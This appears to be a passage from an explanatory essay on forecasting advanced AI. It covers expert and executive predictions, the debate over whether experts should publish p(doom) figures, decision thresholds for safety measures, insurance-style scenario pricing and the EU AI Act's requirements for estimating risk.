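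OpenAI released a solution to one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of the seven. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid. Hassabis had the wrong company and was about two months early, but he was much closer than the typical expert.

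The panel's forecasts look worse than they were because the question's rules delay when a solution counts. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helps to run LEAP, explains in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that the Clay institute must first accept the solution, which happens at least two years after publication. No solution from 2026 can qualify by the end of 2027, so the experts' 10% for that year was too high under the rules, even though AI solved two of the problems in time. The rule also lowers the 2030 figure. A panellist who saw a 40% chance of a solution by 2028, and a 50% chance that the institute would then accept it by 2030, would have answered 20%. Mayland gave 2% for 2027 and 40% for 2030.

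Mayland's forecast depended most on how seriously to take Hassabis. Informed forecasters can't simply be contrasted with company leaders, because the good ones use what the leaders say and discount it, though in this case they discounted it too much. Hassabis was talking about his own laboratory's project, which he knew far better than any panel could. He has no such advantage in predicting how AI will change every occupation, and one success doesn't make up for whatever other executives have got wrong. The next test is Anthropic's date for powerful AI, early 2027. If that date passes without such a system, the 6% from Redwood Research will look much better than the company's forecast.

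### A date in a European budget speech

At least one senior official based a date on what company leaders had said. On 20 May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a conference on the EU budget that during talks on the existing budget, people had expected AI to "approach human reasoning" only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she said. Lifeboat Foundation's *President of European Commission expects human-level AI by 2026* quotes the passage, but "human-level AI" in the title is a stronger claim than "approach human reasoning".

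Scientists then asked for her evidence. An open letter, reprinted in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), says that after a lengthy process the Commission disclosed that she had relied on statements by Dario Amodei, Jensen Huang and Sam Altman. The signatories called these statements marketing. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties made the same accusation, The National (2025) reported. More than 70 AI scientists had signed the letter when RTÉ covered it in *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. Shrishak and Birhane (2025) write in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that the number later passed 200. They also argue that the Commission's AI Continent plan rests on similar speculation. The sentence they quote from the plan, about an expected leap in capabilities, gives no year.

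The speech fits the replacement claim only loosely. Official assessments gave no date, but the survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues was already public, and its estimate of 2047 was close to the date that von der Leyen was abandoning. There is no evidence that she turned to the executives because she lacked an official estimate. She may have preferred an early date because it was more dramatic, or trusted the executives because she thought the people building AI knew best.

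It is debatable whether they knew less. Amodei and Altman could see models that nobody outside their companies had tested, but all three men profit when governments expect AI to advance quickly. The outcome doesn't settle this, because the forecast's terms "approach" and "human reasoning" are too vague to score. Someone impressed by the proof of the Riemann hypothesis may think the forecast came true on time, while most of LEAP's experts still expect AGI to be decades away.

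A better date would probably not have changed her argument. She wanted a budget that could respond fast, arguing that it is "simply impossible to determine today where innovation will lead us". Expert forecasts ranging from the 2030s to the next century support a flexible budget at least as well as a forecast of next year does. The EU's next budget is due to run from 2028 to 2034. The Metaculus median of 2033 falls within that period and LEAP's 2050 well after it, so an official who took both seriously would also have asked for flexibility.

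## Whether experts owe the public a number

Outsiders can check predicted dates for advanced AI once they pass, but not probabilities of extinction, and some researchers conclude that governments should not rely on those probabilities. Others reply that governments will act on some estimate anyway, and that people can at least challenge it if it is public.

### Past cases, models and judgement

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case against the numbers in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to governments acting on the forecasts, though they accept forecasting as research and don't ask forecasters to stop publishing. A government that restricts the open release of AI models takes something away from people who may reasonably doubt the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor think it owes those people an explanation,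 and officials can explain a probability only if the forecaster has explained it to them.

A forecaster could try to justify a probability with past cases, a model or personal judgement. Insurers use past cases to price a driver's risk, based on the accidents of similar drivers. Choosing a different set of "similar" drivers might change the answer by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Choosing similar cases is harder in politics. Philip Tetlock has pointed out that Greece leaving the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For extinction by AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps to estimate how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

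Even thousands of past cases may not be enough to estimate the risk of extinction reliably. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks whose death tolls follow a regular curve. Extending the curve to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists will cause extinction in the next 50 years. But the curve fits the data over a thousandfold range of death tolls, and the calculation extends it over a further ten-millionfold range. If the curve bends down slightly, the estimate could be a thousand times too high.

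Astronomers can model asteroid risk because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear tests help to show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide. There is no comparable physics of AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor find the assumptions shaky, and the method doesn't address loss of control.

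Experts therefore have to rely on judgement to estimate the risk of extinction from AI. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterwards, a quarter of them put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer, such as an AI that cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, notes that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom).

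Modesty can distort judgement too. titotal imagines asking a friend how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to erupt in the next 50 years. The friend knows nothing about volcanoes and says 5%, because being 99% sure of anything seems arrogant. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which is 700 times lower.

### Testing forecasts of rare events

A forecaster who can't explain a number might still ask people to trust a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor respond with a thought experiment. Two forecasters answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first always gives the true probability, and the second does the same except that it never goes below 1%. To be 95% sure that the first gets the better score, a tester would need about a trillion forecasts under the Brier score, or about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, which heavily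 penalises anyone who calls an event nearly impossible when it then happens. So many are needed because the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred, and by less than a percentage point, so luck on the other questions obscures the difference.

These totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, their scores would be identical on 99% of questions, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough. A tester could also ask only about rare events. If someone gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance, and 1% is right, there is only about a 5% chance that none of them will happen. A tester can therefore catch a forecaster who habitually exaggerates small risks, but only by asking a lot of questions.

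A good record on those questions would still be weak evidence of skill at forecasting extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor say they would not believe a forecaster with a good record on elections who predicted that aliens were about to land. In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy did not help identify whose long-term estimates to trust.

They also suspect that most estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that happens. A forecaster who can't decide between 1% and one in a million therefore has reason to answer close to 1%. But a high answer isn't necessarily biased. If the forecaster gives the two figures equal weight, their average is about 0.5%, which is the right figure to act on by Friedman and Zeckhauser's reasoning about urns.

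### What AI will do and what people will choose

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, objects to p(doom) for different reasons. He warns openly about the danger, and when he first met the New York Times reporter who wrote *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), he said there was a 99.5% chance that AI would kill the reporter. But in a thread reproduced in the forum post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he argues that a useful estimate has to be "action-conditional", meaning that it should state what it assumes people will do.

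Suppose disaster can happen only if people build superintelligence with today's methods. One expert thinks there is a 90% chance that they will, and a 20% chance of disaster if they do. Another thinks there is a 20% chance that they will, and a 90% chance of disaster if they do. Both have a p(doom) of 18%. Suppose governments then consider lifting restrictions that have held developers back. The first expert expects the risk to rise to 20% at most, while the second expects it to rise as high as 90%.

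A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay makes a similar point about asteroids. If people were certain to deflect any asteroid heading for Earth, the risk of extinction from one would be close to zero, but it would be foolish to conclude that nobody needs to deflect them. Astronomers avoid this problem by estimating the risk as if nobody would intervene. Climate scenario writers in 2000 could do something similar by assuming no new climate policy. Such a baseline is much harder to define for AI, because people build the systems, and companies try to make them controllable anyway to sell them.

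Yudkowsky adds that people with the same number may have completely different ideas of how AI works, that most people have no training in calibration, and that the number has become "some sort of weird astrological sign". He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Several commenters on *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* found that question harder to answer than a request for a number, because it doesn't specify whose policy or how much risk may remain. One compared it to asking in 1920 which policy would stop Germany from invading France for the next 50 years.

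The same forum post mentions that Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, declined to give an interviewer his p(doom). He was not particularly confident in his answer and thought that asking for off-the-cuff numbers implies that they "matter more than they do". Another commenter thought it would be "crazy" never to give an overall estimate, but said the most useful figures are the chances of a bad outcome under a particular safety plan. Yudkowsky's first objection supports that view, since it is a good reason to replace one number with several but a weaker reason to give none.

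Experts who give a number need to define the outcome as carefully as their assumptions. Vladimir_Nesov (2025), in *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*, imagines that AI leaves humanity the Solar System and takes the rest of the reachable universe. Many people would say humanity had escaped doom, but this outcome is an existential catastrophe under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which includes any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

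### The case for estimating

Defenders of forecasting point out that people who reject numbers still make claims about likelihood. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is "likely to increase x-risk", without saying how likely or by how much. To show that officials turn experts' numbers back into vague feelings, they cite Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. But they use a number themselves to explain why they disagree with her. They write that 15% is about a thousand times too high to count as techno-optimist, which implies a limit of roughly 0.015%.

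A reader asked Narayanan and Kapoor how anyone can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary if nobody can estimate the risk. They answered that the burden of proof lies with people who want to limit others' freedom. This is persuasive if doing nothing leaves everyone as they were. But someone who thinks AI might kill them hasn't agreed to that risk, and could equally ask the government to justify letting companies impose it. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether inaction needs a justification, which no forecast can settle.

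Stating numbers also makes mistakes easier to find. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million. She also thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will help someone shut down the American power grid, and says she would raise her estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand if that happened. These figures contradict one another, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already puts the overall risk at one in 100,000 or more, at least ten times her current estimate. If she had said only that the risk was negligible but that a blackout would worry her, nobody could have noticed the contradiction.

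In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Liam Robins (2025) tried to state all his assumptions and asked readers to say where they disagreed. The second decimal place is false precision, but a reader who rejects one assumption can change it and see how the total changes.

Breaking a forecast into steps can also mislead. titotal recalls that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had divided the contest into six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which comes to 1.6%. He later acknowledged that his estimate was far too low. His mistake was most likely treating the stages as independent, although a candidate who survives the early ones is probably stronger than he looked and more likely to survive the rest. Forecasters can easily make the same mistake when they multiply the probabilities of the steps towards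 an AI catastrophe.

Numbers can also show that opinion is changing. In mid-December 2021 forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34%. By 28 January it was 45%, and on 11 February it rose to 70%. Russia invaded on 24 February. In late January President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", which would have fitted any of those figures. But the forecasters could watch troops gathering at a border, and evidence about extinction by AI is much harder to interpret.

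titotal accepts that a guess can contain information. Someone who has no idea how many people live in Tanzania still knows that it is more than ten and fewer than a trillion. The size of other countries narrows the range further, so a guess can be wrong only by so much. The chance of extinction has no such lower limit, since it could be one in a thousand or one in a trillion. titotal concludes that the estimates are more likely to confuse people than to inform them. Whether that is true depends partly on how exact an answer the decision requires.

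### When the number changes the decision

If a safety measure costs 1 unit and halves the risk of a catastrophe that would cost 100 units, it saves 50*p* units on average, where *p* is the risk without the measure. It is worth buying if 50*p* is more than 1, that is, if *p* is above 2%.

The median expert on the LEAP panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The table shows the measure's average gain after costs, at the original price and at a tenth of that price.

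| Cost of the measure | Break-even risk | Gain if the risk is 1% | Gain if the risk is 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 unit | 2% | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| 0.1 units | 0.2% | +0.4 | +2.4 |

At the higher price, the decision depends on the risk estimate. An official who accepts the other figures but rejects the measure is acting as if the risk were below 2%, and still has to decide if experts decline to give a figure. At the lower price, both of the panel's medians favour buying, so there is no need to argue about whether the risk is 1% or 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice works best in this second case. They want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible, much like the robust policies that some climate researchers look for.

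The lack of a lower limit also matters less than it seemed. At either price, an official who is sure that the risk is below one in a thousand doesn't need to know how far below, unless the loss is enormous. If someone values humanity's whole future at 100 million units instead of 100, the costlier measure is worth buying at a risk of one in 50 million, which no forecaster can tell apart from one in a billion. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the formula for expected loss, probability multiplied by the size of the loss, doesn't determine what value to put on humanity's future.

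The calculation also depends on how well the measure works. If it removed only a tenth of the risk, the break-even point at the higher price would be 10%, and neither median would justify the measure. Public arguments about p(doom) rarely address how much of the risk a measure would remove, although this can change the decision just as easily.

Officials sometimes do better to learn more before deciding. The panel's median with no assumption about speed was 2%, exactly the break-even point, so buying the measure now gains nothing on average. That median is consistent with a one in four chance of rapid progress. An official who could wait to see how fast AI advances would buy only in the rapid case, for an average gain of about 0.4 units (0.25 × 1.5). But waiting helps only if the measure still works when the official buys it.

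Some people think the risk already exceeds any sensible threshold for action. The forum post *Cutting AI Safety Down to Size* treats a 5% chance of extinction or catastrophe as more than enough reason to try to pause AI, and differences above that level as mostly irrelevant to what to do. On this view, it hardly matters whether Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" or Yudkowsky's 99.5% is closer to the truth, but the difference between 1% and 5% could matter a great deal.

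This suggests a limited duty. Experts have the strongest reason to give an estimate when credible figures fall on both sides of the point where an official's decision would change, and when the official would otherwise have to guess. Often they need only say which side of that point the risk is probably on, and why. Narayanan and Kapoor also ask for reasons. They praise the 2022 tournament for publishing its participants' reasoning, and think governments should ignore surveys that only report researchers' answers.

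### Ways of giving less than a single number

Experts who dislike both silence and a single figure have several other options. Each leaves something out.

| Format | Example | What it hides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Range | 1 to 5% | Where in the range the risk probably lies, and how likely it is to fall outside |
| Conditional estimate | 1% if progress is slow, 5% if it is rapid | How likely each condition is |
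| Odds with a confidence rating | 2%, with low confidence | How far the odds might move, and in which direction |
| Set of probabilities | Every figure from 1 to 5%, with none favoured | Which figure to act on |
| Priced scenario | A 0.1% chance per year of one particular attack, with losses of $20 billion | Disasters that nobody has imagined |

A range is the easiest answer to give, and *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* suggests that most people should answer "somewhere between X and Y%". But a range of 1 to 5% doesn't settle whether to buy the measure that costs 1 unit. A conditional estimate is a little more useful because it shows what to find out next. If the risk is 1% under slow progress and 5% under rapid progress, the measure is worth buying when the chance of rapid progress is above 25%.

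Officials can see from a confidence rating that an estimate is weak, but not whether they should act on it. Readers may also mistake low confidence for low probability, as with the IPCC's second sea-level projection.

An expert who gives a set of probabilities treats several figures as equally defensible and refuses to weigh them against one another. Someone could treat Andrew Lohn's half-hidden die this way. If every figure in the set supports the same decision, as with the measure that costs 0.1 units, the expert has avoided a pointless argument. Otherwise, someone has to choose a decision rule. A cautious minister would use 5% and buy the costlier measure, while one who feared overregulation would use 1% and refuse it. The expert has avoided false precision, but the minister's attitude to risk now determines which figure is used. The expert also has to justify the ends of the set, and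 1% is no easier to justify as a minimum than as a best guess.

Pricing scenarios is the most elaborate option. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that nobody can list everything AI might do, which arises before any question of probability. Its model comes from American terrorism insurance. In one exercise, the government asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and a large amount of radioactive caesium exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday. Nothing like it had ever happened, but the insurers could look up which buildings and workers they covered nearby.

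Carpenter and colleagues propose doing the same for AI, and asking for probabilities as well:

1. One team writes a detailed account of a catastrophe. In their example, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and spreads it through 20 New York subway cars, exposing 5,000 people.
2. A separate group of underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, estimates how likely this is over a given period and how much it would cost if it happened.
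3. The underwriters also revise their estimates as real events occur.
4. The first team combines the results into an overall estimate, publishes it with the story, and writes the next one.

The two groups work independently, so the people who invent the disaster don't decide how likely it is. Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to counter both complacency and panic, because it exposes neglected dangers and forces people to put odds on frightening ones. If the underwriters gave the subway attack a 0.1% chance per year and a cost of $20 billion, its expected cost would be $20 million a year, which a city could compare with the price of better detectors.

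Adding details to a story makes it easier to price but less likely. The chance of an attack on those 20 cars on one February morning is far smaller than the chance of any AI-assisted nerve-agent attack, though the detailed version may feel more real. The team would need to price many variations to cover the general danger, without counting the same attack twice. Even if every price were right, the total would be a minimum, because it would leave out catastrophes that nobody had thought of. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can't eliminate this kind of ignorance. The approach also seems better suited to disasters that insurers could survive than to extinction, for which underwriters have no comparable losses.

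### What European law asks for

Governments have acted while this argument continues. In 2024 the OECD's foresight staff were working with the forecasting company Hypermind on probabilities for future AI developments to inform policy, according to the minutes of an expert group (OECD (2024)). The European Union has gone further and put probability into law.

The EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be, but doesn't explain how to calculate either. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) found no official method in anything from the Commission's first impact assessment to its recent guidelines. It is also unclear whether the probability should be for harm in a single use or across all uses. A chatbot that causes serious harm in one conversation in ten million is very unlikely to do so in any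 given conversation, but almost certain to do so at least once in a year of 100 million conversations.

Gasiola and colleagues worry about "risk hacking", where a company chooses whichever interpretation suits it. The company could collect little data, observe no harm and report a probability of zero. They recommend asking for estimates under several interpretations. They also argue that the Act puts severity first, since it bans some uses of AI however unlikely the harm is, which makes a probability unnecessary for those uses.

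A code of practice sets out the details for the most powerful general-purpose models. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), codes under Article 56 of the Act should take account of how severe and how probable the risks are. Independent experts drafted the safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, and assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs commits to estimating "the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk, which broadly means a large-scale danger from the most capable models.

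Under the code, developers can give the estimate as a percentage or a sum in euros, but also as a table entry such as "probability: unlikely" beside "impact: high". A developer can therefore meet the commitment without a number, using the kind of phrase that Sherman Kent's colleagues understood in such different ways in 1951. The developer reports to the EU's AI Office, which has to respect commercial confidentiality, so the duty is mainly to a regulator, not the public.

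The code requires more detail about timelines. Developers must define measurable levels of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one level that the model has not yet reached. They must then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but they must state their assumptions and uncertainties. When they judge whether a risk is acceptable, they must also leave a safety margin that allows for how accurate similar past assessments have been.

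Providers of AI systems for "high-risk" uses, such as assisting judges, have separate duties to assess the risks and reduce them to an acceptable level. The EU has postponed these duties by 16 months, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

The European Commission has since discussed with the code's signatories how structured forecasting could make their timeline estimates more rigorous. It is also considering combined forecasts for the whole industry, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*. These forecasts would draw on companies that can see their own unreleased models, unlike outside panels. But each developer defines its own risk levels, so the Commission would first have to make sure they were all forecasting the same thing.
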